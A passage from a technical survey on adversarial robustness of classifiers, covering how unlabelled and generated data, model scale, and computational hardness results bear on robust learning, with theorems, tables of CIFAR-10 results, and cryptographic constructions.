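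He also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example's gradient is zero at the solution, so the updates shrink to zero as the weights approach it. Under attack, some examples still have nonzero gradients at the best weights, so a constant step size moves the weights away. This may help explain why robust error on CIFAR-10 drops right after a cut in the learning rate. It cannot explain why robust test error then rises while robust training error keeps falling, because the proof is about a learner that never reuses an example and so has no training set to overfit.

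## Do more data or larger models close the gap in practice?

Extra images were the only remedy Rice and colleagues tried that clearly improved on early stopping, and those images had machine-generated labels. This leaves open how much a robust learner needs true labels, or even real images. Extra data and larger networks have greatly raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017, but the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of the attacked test images.

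### Unlabelled examples

A robust classifier has to give one answer throughout U(x), and an unlabelled input shows where this requirement applies just as well as a labelled one. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turn this observation into a theorem for the Gaussian model, in which robust accuracy takes many more examples than ordinary accuracy. Their method is self-training:

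1. It averages the vectors yx over the few labelled examples, which gives a weight vector w.
2. It labels every unlabelled input x with the sign of ⟨w,x⟩. These are called pseudo-labels.
3. It averages the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label, and uses the result as the final weights.

The final weights equal m·θ plus noise, where θ is the true class centre and m is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. The noise shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows, but m stays the same. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, m is 1/3, and the learner needs about nine times as many inputs as it would with true labels. The pseudo-labels depend slightly on the noise in the inputs, but this adds only a vector of length at most 0.8σ, while m·θ has length m√d.

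In the earlier example with d = 3,072, σ = 4.8 and r = 0.25, the classifier learned from one labelled example has a robust error of 48%. It labels unaltered inputs with 99% accuracy, so ten unlabelled inputs are enough to bring the robust error below 0.1% on a typical sample. In the general theorem, n₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of 1/3. Adding 288·r²·√(d·n₀) unlabelled inputs gives an expected robust error of at most 0.1%, provided r²√(d/n₀) exceeds a constant. With true labels, 4·r²·√(d·n₀) examples are enough. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a Gaussian mixture.

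Self-training needs more unlabelled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs carries signal, m shrinks by a factor of α, and the total number of inputs has to grow by a factor of 1/α². If half of the inputs are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many.

Carmon and colleagues ask whether enough unlabelled data closes every gap of this kind. When some classifier in a class F of finite VC dimension has zero robust risk, the optimal agnostic learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri supplies a short argument that it does:

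1. Train an ordinary learner on the labelled examples until its error is η, and use it to pseudo-label a fresh unlabelled sample.
2. The perfectly robust classifier disagrees with the pseudo-labels only where they are wrong, so its robust risk measured against them is η.
3. The agnostic learner comes within η of that with on the order of d/η unlabelled inputs, where d is now the VC dimension of F.
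4. The pseudo-labels differ from the true labels on a share η of inputs, so the true robust risk is at most 3η.

The learner therefore needs only as many labels as ordinary learning does, up to a constant factor. For the hard separated classes of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it needs on the order of ρ²/ε labels and d/ε unlabelled inputs. The argument is of little use when the classes overlap so much that η cannot be small.

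Experiments on images agree with the theory. Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, used it to pseudo-label 500,000 more photographs, and then trained a second network adversarially on both sets. The second network reached 62.5% robust accuracy at radius 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the TRADES network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images improved robust accuracy only with adversarial training. About 8,000 true labels were enough to beat a network trained with all 50,000.

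SVHN allows a cleaner comparison because its 531,000 extra images come with labels that an experimenter can remove. At radius 4/255 the results were:

| Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same and 531,000 unlabelled images | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 images with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise found that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images give over 95% of the improvement in robustness that the same number of labelled images would. The extra images for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. Few other tasks have unlabelled data that matches the labelled data so closely.

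### Generated images

Since 2021, most of the progress has come from diffusion models, which generate new images by gradually removing noise. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Results from 2021 on use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so the accuracies in the first two rows are somewhat inflated by comparison. The 2021 figure is from *Auto-ART* (2026).

| Year | What changed | Robust accuracy |
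|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training on the 50,000 training images | 45.8% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 62.5% |
| 2021 | Images from early diffusion models | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Images from better diffusion models | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a better balance of data and network size | 73.71% |
| 2025 | A large vision transformer and 50 million generated images | 74.97% |

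The last two rows come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025).

The best figure in 2026 depends on which evaluation one trusts. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such networks, ranks the 73.71% network first and does not list the transformer of Wu and colleagues among its leading entries. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% for MeanSparse, which adds an operator to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues after training. However, RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to this operator lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original network. The highest published figure that has not been lowered by an adapted attack is therefore 74.97%.

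A diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images cannot contain more information about the true distribution than those images and the assumptions built into the model. Yet its output helps. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer with different shares of generated images and measured robust accuracy with a 40-step attack:

| Share of generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
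|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The experiments of Schmidt and colleagues did not settle whether CIFAR-10 contains too little information for robust accuracy or adversarial training uses that information badly. Since the generator was trained on only the same images, much of the deficit must come from the training method. The first row exaggerates the difference, however, because Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping, and a network trained on the same 50,000 images for a thousand epochs is likely to overfit. With generated data, longer training instead raised robust accuracy from 71.3% after 2,000 epochs to 72.5% after 6,000.

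A diffusion model may be useful for more than generating training images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also train the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features on each image, and report consistent gains in ordinary and robust accuracy.

More data has not eliminated the loss of ordinary accuracy in robust networks. Bunzel finds that 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks average 87.5% ordinary accuracy, about 7.6 points below ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust networks average 93.7%, while the best ordinarily trained network reaches 99.5%.

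### A predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far scale alone could go. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the test loss under attack with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other quantities are fitted constants. The first two terms vanish as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, and the fitted E falls from 0.56 for one of their best generators to 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one.

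According to the fit, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to train a network about 3.0 times as large on a dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this measure, the record network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the record network.

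The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors available in 2024. The study's best network used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and the exact plateau is uncertain.

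To find out what the remaining error consists of, they examined the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 classified each one. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the image no longer showed its original label clearly enough for people to recognize it. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

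The agreement between this figure and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but the human study was small, its participants were not independent, and they misclassified some of the images before any attack. The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because constant-in-the-ball robust error counts any label other than the original as a mistake, even when the attack has turned a horse into something else. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%.

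### Scale without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied 36 existing image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet images in six ways, including random perturbations, geometric masks laid over the picture, common corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. Averaged over the six categories, it follows

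attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

The formula gives an error rate of 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion, so about 18,000 times as much data removes about a third of the errors. Ten times as many parameters lowered the error rate by 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for ten times as much data. Larger models tended to have larger datasets (correlation 0.59), so neither number isolates the effect of one factor. Data quality also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an error rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but did not match it.

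These alterations have no norm limit, and the attacker does not optimize them against a particular model. The study is therefore evidence about unusual images, and its slopes provide little information about robust error at radius 8/255.

### The error that no classifier can avoid

Some robust error is a property of the distribution. When the perturbation sets of a positive and a negative example share a point, the two form a conflicting pair, and every classifier errs on at least one of them, as in the six-point example from the first section.

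Optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, finds the smallest total error that these conflicts force. Suppose the two classes are equally common. Pair the positive distribution with the negative one at a cost of 0 for each conflicting pair and 1 for every other pair, and let C be the lowest possible average cost. Then

lowest robust risk of any classifier = (1 − C)/2.

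For the six points on the line, at r = 1.2 we can form two conflicting pairs, −1 with 1 and −0.5 with 0.5, while −3 and 3 conflict with no other point. So C = 1/3 and the lowest robust error is 2/6 = 1/3, which the threshold at −0.8 achieves. At r = 0.6, only −0.5 and 0.5 conflict, so C = 2/3 and the lowest robust error is 1/6.

Any classifier must fail on at least one example in each conflicting pair, so the error can't be lower. A classifier can reach this error because, by a duality theorem, dropping one suitably chosen example from each pair in the best pairing removes all conflicts. It can then answer +1 on every perturbation of the remaining positive examples and −1 elsewhere. With three or more classes, the pairing still gives a lower bound, but the true minimum may be higher.

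Applying the formula to a training sample can badly underestimate the lowest robust error for the distribution. For the two Gaussian classes from the discussion of probabilistic robustness, that error is 15.9% in 3,072 dimensions under a Euclidean attack of one standard deviation. Two random examples from opposite classes are about 78 standard deviations apart, but they conflict only if they are within 2 standard deviations of each other. A sample of any realistic size therefore has no conflicting pairs, and the formula gives 0.

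Xiong and colleagues describe a related property called concentration. In a highly concentrated distribution, any region of moderate probability covers nearly all of the probability once it expands slightly in all directions. An attack expands the region where a classifier errs in this way, because it can push nearby inputs into that region. Every classifier with some ordinary error on such a distribution therefore has a large robust error, and more data cannot help.

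### The law of robustness

More parameters are a separate resource from more data. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many of them. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change with its input. For n examples in d dimensions and a class of functions with p parameters, their law of robustness says that any function whose training loss is below the noise level by a fixed amount has

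L at least of order √(nd/p).

The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d over typical inputs. Gaussian inputs of length about 1 satisfy it, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The law also assumes that the labels contain noise. The idea of the proof is:

1. To fit the noise, a function has to vary in step with n random errors.
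2. Because smooth functions vary so little under isoperimetry, one fixed function does this with a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²), up to constants in the exponent.
3. A class with p parameters behaves like a list of about e^p functions, so it is likely to contain a successful one only if p is at least of order nd/L².

For the CIFAR-10 training set, nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 50,000 parameters that fits the noise must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, while one with 154 million parameters can have a constant near 1. If images lie near a lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface replaces d and fewer parameters are needed. The law applies only to networks that fit the noise. The networks of Bartoldson and colleagues train on most generated images about once, so they have little chance to memorize errors in individual labels.

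A Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying the classifier's score by 100 raises the constant without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction. They prove that a classifier that fits the training labels better than the best achievable risk must have low stability unless p is of order nd. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability increased with network width, as test accuracy did.

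A large average distance to the decision boundary is still a weak guarantee against an attacker, because half of the inputs may be far from the boundary and the other half right next to it. The average also includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the theorem does not bound the robust error on new examples.

Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust generalization an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, approach it for the squared loss. If σ² is the label noise, R the ordinary training loss and r the attack radius, they show that

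robust generalization gap ≥ σ² − (√R + L·r)².

A smooth function with R well below σ² also has a small robust training loss, but no function can have a test loss below σ². For σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and L·r = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. The lower bound is 0.03 when r = 0, so it reflects memorized label noise and weakens as the attack gets stronger. It doesn't explain why the gap on CIFAR-10 is so much larger under attack.

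Without isoperimetry, their lower bound on L is of order n^(1/d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound hardly changes with the amount of data. At low training error, their refined bound also depends on the attack radius. Neither bound shows that a small robust training error leads to a small robust test error.

### When a robust classifier must be enormous

The law of robustness requires a number of parameters proportional to nd, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. Binghui Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that low robust error on new examples can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a linear classifier has zero ordinary error and the classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist.

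A simple construction shows why. The first d − 1 coordinates of the data lie on a grid of points spaced more than 2r apart, and each grid point has an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is r or −r, according to the label. An ordinary classifier needs only the last coordinate, but the attacker can set it to 0 at every point. A robust classifier must then encode the label of each grid point separately.

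At r = 8/255, each coordinate of an image fits 16 grid values. Ten coordinates give 16⁹, or about 69 billion, points with unrelated labels, and 3,072 coordinates give about 10^3,698. A class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of points can't produce most of the possible labellings, even approximately. The VC dimension of a neural network is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, so the number of parameters must grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, d.

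This is compatible with the 2026 theorem that robust learning needs no more data than standard learning in the worst case. That theorem compares the learner with the best classifier in F, and for most labellings of the grid, every network of moderate size has a high robust risk.

Photographs don't have arbitrary labels at every point of a grid, so we can't infer from the construction how large a robust image classifier must be. Li and colleagues also show that if the data lie on a surface of dimension k, a network whose size is exponential in k is enough, and that for some such data the size must grow exponentially in k.

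## Can a robust classifier exist and still be infeasible to learn?

The sample bounds for robust learning cover the number of examples needed but not the computing time. Montasser showed that bagging needs relatively few calls to robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), but for some classes even one call is computationally infeasible. A small robust classifier can therefore exist, and a modest sample can be enough to identify it, even when no practical algorithm can find it.

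Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, separate three obstacles to robust learning. If none of them applies, a good algorithm exists but nobody has found it yet.

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Classes whose perturbation sets overlap |
| There are too few examples to identify one | Gaussian clouds with far fewer than r²√d examples |
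| Finding one takes too much computation | The cryptographic tasks below |

They also show that if the data come from a known family of N distributions, each with a robust classifier, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) over those N classifiers needs only on the order of log N examples. If neural networks with W weights and L layers can generate the two classes, on the order of W·L examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for a slightly smaller perturbation radius. However, checking the N candidates one by one takes time proportional to N, which may be exponential in the dimension.

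### Learners that use only averages

To prove that computation can be the obstacle, Bubeck and colleagues restrict how the learner uses data. In Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, the learner submits a function that gives each labelled example a number between 0 and 1. It then receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error of at most τ, and never sees individual examples. About T/τ² examples suffice for T queries, so 1,000 queries at τ = 0.01 correspond to about 10 million examples. Stochastic gradient descent, logistic regression and support vector machines fit the model because they use the data only through averages such as gradients.

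The hard task hides the difference between the classes in a few secret directions of a d-dimensional space. In a small version with one secret direction, class A takes the values 1 and −1 along that direction with probability 1/2 each. Class B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Along the secret direction, both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian, and in every direction perpendicular to it both are standard Gaussian. Anyone who knows the secret direction can classify robustly, because values from different classes are at least √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73 apart.

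A learner that doesn't know the direction sees almost no difference between the classes. Along a random direction, the classes' first three moments agree and their fourth moments differ by about 2/d². For d = 3,072, this difference is about 0.0000002, and detecting it takes more than 10¹³ examples. Each additional matched moment shrinks the difference by a factor of about √d. The full construction matches more moments as d grows and uses several secret directions to move the classes farther apart.

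This task is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues therefore add one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. The resulting task has three properties:

- A linear classifier that reads the added coordinate has no ordinary errors, and a learner finds it in polynomial time.
- On the order of d examples determine a classifier that withstands Euclidean attacks of a fixed size much larger than ρ.
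- Against attacks slightly larger than ρ, which can erase the added coordinate, any statistical-query learner needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

The theorem does not cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task is hard for those too. In 2018, the only problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical-query algorithms but solvable in polynomial time involved solving linear equations over finite fields.

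### Pseudorandom strings

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) drops the restriction to averages and relies on a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from truly random bits, where "efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with input length.

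Suppose the generator stretches 500 bits to 1,000. Class A consists of its outputs and class B of uniformly random strings. There are at most 2^500 outputs, so at most about one random string in two billion lies within 100 flipped bits of an output. A classifier that answers A whenever some output lies within 50 flipped bits is therefore almost perfectly robust against an attacker who can flip 50 bits. But no efficient program can compute this classifier, because none beats chance on this task even without an attacker.

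To make the robust classifier efficient but hard to find, the construction uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which works with a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognize the generator's outputs efficiently. Doing so without the primes would contradict the quadratic residuosity assumption that, roughly, no efficient program can tell squares modulo N from similar-looking non-squares. As before, an added coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

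Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in this argument. The primes help to recognize an intact output, but the attacker may have flipped some of its bits. Trying every combination of up to three flips in 1,000 bits takes about 167 million checks, while trying every combination of up to 50 would take about 10^85. Nobody knows whether the primes allow an efficient classifier that withstands more than a constant number of flips.

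### A construction that survives large attacks

Degwekar and colleagues close the gap with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. They hide the label with a pseudorandom function F_k. This function gives one bit for every string x and is easy to compute for anyone who has the key k. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict its value at a new string noticeably better than chance, even after seeing many other values. The task draws its examples as follows, with one secret key throughout:

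1. Draw a random string x and a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Compute a check bit c, which is F_k(x) if the label is 0 and the opposite bit if the label is 1.
3. Encode the pair (x, c) with the error-correcting code.
4. Put the label itself in front as a single plain bit.

An ordinary learner reads the front bit and makes no errors. An attacker can set that bit to 0 in every example, changing at most one bit in each. A classifier with the key ignores the front bit, decodes the rest and compares c with F_k(x). It classifies correctly even if the attacker flips an eighth of the encoded bits.

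The obstacle is computing time, not a shortage of examples. Suppose the key has 128 bits. Each training example reveals one value of F_k, and if wrong keys behave like random functions, each example rules out about half of them. With 148 examples, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in a million. But a computer that tests a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

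A faster method would break the pseudorandom function. Suppose an efficient learner reached 60% accuracy against this attack. Anyone could then use it to predict F_k:

1. Collect the values of F_k at many random strings, build training examples from them as above, and run the learner.
2. For a new string x, pick a random bit c, encode (x, c), put a 0 in front and classify the result.
3. Predict F_k(x) = c if the classifier answers 0, and the opposite bit if it answers 1.

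This prediction would be right 60% of the time, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Cryptographers regard the existence of one-way functions as their minimal assumption. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) studies limiting the attacker's computing power as a defence for other tasks, but this would not help here because the attack only overwrites one bit.

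If the task replaces F_k with a function that no efficient program can compute much better than by guessing, robust classifiers still exist, but none can be computed efficiently. This version needs no cryptographic assumption.

The plain label bit makes these tasks look contrived, but Degwekar and colleagues also give a task without one. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Without an attacker, a learner can recover the code from examples by linear algebra, and can even generate new examples. When an attacker flips a few bits at random, linear algebra no longer works, and telling the classes apart becomes as hard as learning parity with noise, a standard hard problem in cryptography. However, whoever creates the code can plant a secret set of checks in it, each involving only a few bits. A few flips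 leave most of these checks unaffected, so the checks give an efficient robust classifier that tolerates on the order of √m flips in m bits.

### The win-win theorem

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a task has a classifier that is robustly correct on at least 90% of the examples in each class. Suppose also that there is one efficient attack under which every efficiently learned classifier has at most 60% accuracy. Then one-way functions exist. The proof has four steps:

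1. Apply the attack to the examples of both classes, which gives two new distributions.
2. The robust classifier answers "class 1" on at least 90% of the attacked examples from class 1 and on at most 10% of those from class 0, so the two distributions are very different.
3. No efficient algorithm can tell them apart well, because a learner could use that algorithm as its classifier.
4. By a known theorem, any two distributions that a program can sample from, and that are very different but hard to tell apart, yield a one-way function.

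Some tasks can be turned into a form of public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender draws an example from the class with that label and applies the attack. The receiver recovers the bit with the robust classifier. This works only if the sender can generate fresh examples and someone can create the task together with its robust classifier.

The theorem is "win-win" because either an efficient robust learner exists or the task provides new cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if image classification produced cryptography, so they suggest, as an optimistic reading, that efficient robust learning is possible for natural tasks and that no one has found the right algorithm yet.

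This reading has weaknesses. The theorem requires a single attack that works against every classifier, whereas projected gradient descent computes new perturbations for each network. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against such attacks also implies one-way functions. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so finding one in a natural task would be surprising but not contradictory. "Efficient" also means only that the learner runs in polynomial time, which can still be far too slow to use.

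### Are photographs this hard?

In the cryptographic tasks, every efficient learner does no better than chance under attack. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the best networks reach about 75% robust accuracy, and this has risen with more data and computation, so CIFAR-10 is not hard in the same way. A weaker kind of hardness could still explain part of the remaining error, but nobody has shown this.

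Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question for their thesis is whether robust learning is hard for natural distributions, and note that there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images is. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) describes the cryptographic tasks as artificial because they do not correspond to natural classes of classifiers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these tasks still rule out a general method that turns every efficient ordinary learner into an efficient robust one, so a positive result must use some property of the class or the data.

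### Halfspaces

Halfspaces are the best-understood natural class. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows that RERM is efficient for halfspaces in the realizable setting if an efficient program can check whether a point z lies in U(x) and, if it does not, return a hyperplane separating z from U(x). U(x) need not be convex. The program can use its convex hull instead, because a halfspace that classifies all of U(x) correctly also classifies the hull correctly.

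The algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, which maintains a region of weight vectors that contains all the solutions:

1. It tests the weight vector w at the centre of the region.
2. For each training example, it searches U(x) for a point z that w misclassifies. The score is linear in z, so the separation program makes this search efficient.
3. If it finds such a z, it cuts off the part of the region where z is misclassified, and starts again with a smaller region.
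4. If it finds none, w makes no robust errors on the sample.

This covers all the usual norm-bounded attacks, and rotations and translations of images if a separation program for them is available. An approximate separation program is also necessary, since without one there is no efficient way to compute even the robust error of a given halfspace. When each label is flipped at random with a fixed probability η below 1/2, the same paper gives an efficient algorithm that reaches a robust risk of at most η + ε for every ℓp attack.

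When label errors are arbitrary (the agnostic setting), learning halfspaces is intractable even without an attacker. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore require only that the learner output a halfspace whose robust risk at radius 0.9r is at most 1.1 times the best robust risk at radius r, plus ε. For inputs in the unit ball, this relaxed problem is equivalent to the classical problem of learning halfspaces with a margin.

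Their algorithm uses an online learner that makes at most M mistakes when some halfspace fits the data with margin r. It repeatedly picks a random training point that the current halfspace gets wrong and gives it to the online learner. If the best halfspace also gets this point wrong, the point misleads the learner. But while the current halfspace is more than 10% worse than the best one, the best halfspace gets a fixed share of these points right. About M picks in a row that the best halfspace gets right are enough, and the algorithm restarts until this happens, which takes a number of attempts exponential in M.

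M is of order 1/r² for Euclidean attacks and (log d)/r² for ℓ∞ attacks, so the running times are 2^O(1/r²) and d^O(1/r²), times a polynomial. With r = 0.1, d = 3,072 and hidden constants set to 1, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 10³⁴⁹. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no proper learner can be much faster for ℓ∞ attacks, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that no subexponential algorithm can even approximately solve the satisfiability problem 3SAT). Their result does not rule out a faster improper learner.

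### Degree-2 polynomials

An attacker makes degree-2 polynomial threshold functions computationally harder to learn. These classifiers output the sign of a polynomial whose terms multiply at most two coordinates. Ordinary learning is efficient in the realizable setting because one can treat every product of two coordinates as a new coordinate and learn a halfspace. For a CIFAR-10 image, the polynomial has about 4.7 million coefficients, which linear programming can find in polynomial time.

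Checking whether a polynomial classifier is robust to an ℓ∞ attack on one example means finding the polynomial's largest or smallest value over a box around that example. For a linear function, the attacker can choose the worst change to each coordinate independently. For a quadratic function, the worst change to one coordinate depends on the changes to the others, and the general problem is NP-hard.

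Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) prove in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* that this difficulty carries over to learning. If the learner must be robust at the full radius, even finding a degree-2 threshold function with a constant error below 1/4 is computationally hard, although some function in the class has zero robust risk. RERM is therefore also intractable for this class unless NP = RP, that is, unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The result covers only learners that must output a member of the class, so an improper learner might avoid the hardness.

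The problem can be solved efficiently if the learner may settle for a smaller radius. A convex relaxation finds a point that is at least as harmful as the worst perturbation but may lie outside the box by a factor of order √log d. The resulting classifier is robust at the original radius divided by this factor. For d = 3,072, √(ln d) is about 2.8, so ignoring constants, data that some degree-2 function separates robustly at 8/255 would give a classifier robust at about 3/255. Awasthi and colleagues also show that shrinking the radius by a constant factor isn't enough, since learning remains hard if the factor is below some small power of log d.

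### Robust learning on Gaussian data

Assumptions about the inputs make agnostic learning easier. On standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the usual agnostic learner for halfspaces is polynomial regression. It fits a polynomial to the labels by minimizing the average absolute error, then predicts by checking whether the polynomial exceeds a threshold. Its error is at most ε above that of the best halfspace, and its running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

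Polynomial regression may output a classifier that is not robust, even though halfspaces are. *Boundary volume* is the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point that gets a different prediction. For a halfspace through the origin, it is about 0.8r when r is small, or 0.8% at r = 0.01. The sign of the degree-100 polynomial x₁·…·x₁₀₀ flips when any one of these coordinates crosses zero, so its boundary volume at r = 0.01 is about 55%.

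Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, fix this while keeping the running time within d^Õ(1/ε²). The data may follow any log-concave distribution with Gaussian-like tails and the same variance in every direction, such as the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube. The algorithm constrains the regression so that random noise rarely changes the prediction, divides the space into four parts with different thresholds, and then flips the prediction wherever most nearby points get the opposite one. The error is within O(ε) of the best halfspace's, and the boundary volume is O(r + ε). Robust risk is at most the sum of ordinary error and boundary volume, so it exceeds the best halfspace's error by at most O(r + ε).

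Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, extend the result in November 2026 from halfspaces to every class of robust functions, for Gaussian inputs. They consider all functions whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r. Their learner's error is at most ε above the best error in this class, its boundary volume is O(Kr), and its running time is

d^Õ( K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴ ).

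If Kr is at most of order ε, this becomes d^Õ(K²/ε²), which matches the running time of the best known non-robust learner up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The table compares it with statistical-query lower bounds, which apply even to learners that need not be robust. The entries are exponents of d, up to constant factors and, for the learner, logarithmic factors.

| Class | K | Robust learner, Kr of order ε | Lower bound |
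|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean balls | constant | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √(log m) | (log m)/ε² | (log m)/(log log m) + 1/ε² |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | m | m²/ε² | m²/ε² |

A direct approach would fit a polynomial p and penalize the difference between its largest and smallest values within distance r of each input, but computing these values is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a, and use Q(x, 0) for the prediction. They require that Q changes at least as fast with a as it does in any direction of x. Moving from (x, r) to (y, 0), for any y within distance r of x, then cannot increase Q, because the decrease from lowering a outweighs any increase from moving x. Similarly, moving from (x, −r) to (y, 0) cannot decrease it. Therefore

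Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r) for every y within distance r of x.

For a linear function ⟨w,x⟩, setting Q(x, a) = ⟨w,x⟩ + a‖w‖₂ makes the two bounds exactly equal to the worst scores under attack. In general the bounds may be loose, but the requirement is convex in the coefficients of Q, so an efficient algorithm can enforce it. The actual algorithm enforces a slightly weaker version of the requirement on average and then smooths Q. Lange and colleagues credit the idea of the extra coordinate to the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

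The result shows that robust learning in this setting takes little more computation than non-robust learning, but neither learner is practical. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, both have a running time of d^100 (ignoring constants and logarithms), or 10^200 for inputs with only 100 coordinates.

The Gaussian assumption is also essential for a class this broad. Without it, the inputs could come from exponentially many equally likely, far-apart points with arbitrary labels, like the grid that requires a robust network to be enormous. A learner would then need to see a constant fraction of the points to do well.

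## Does it help if the attacker has limited computation?

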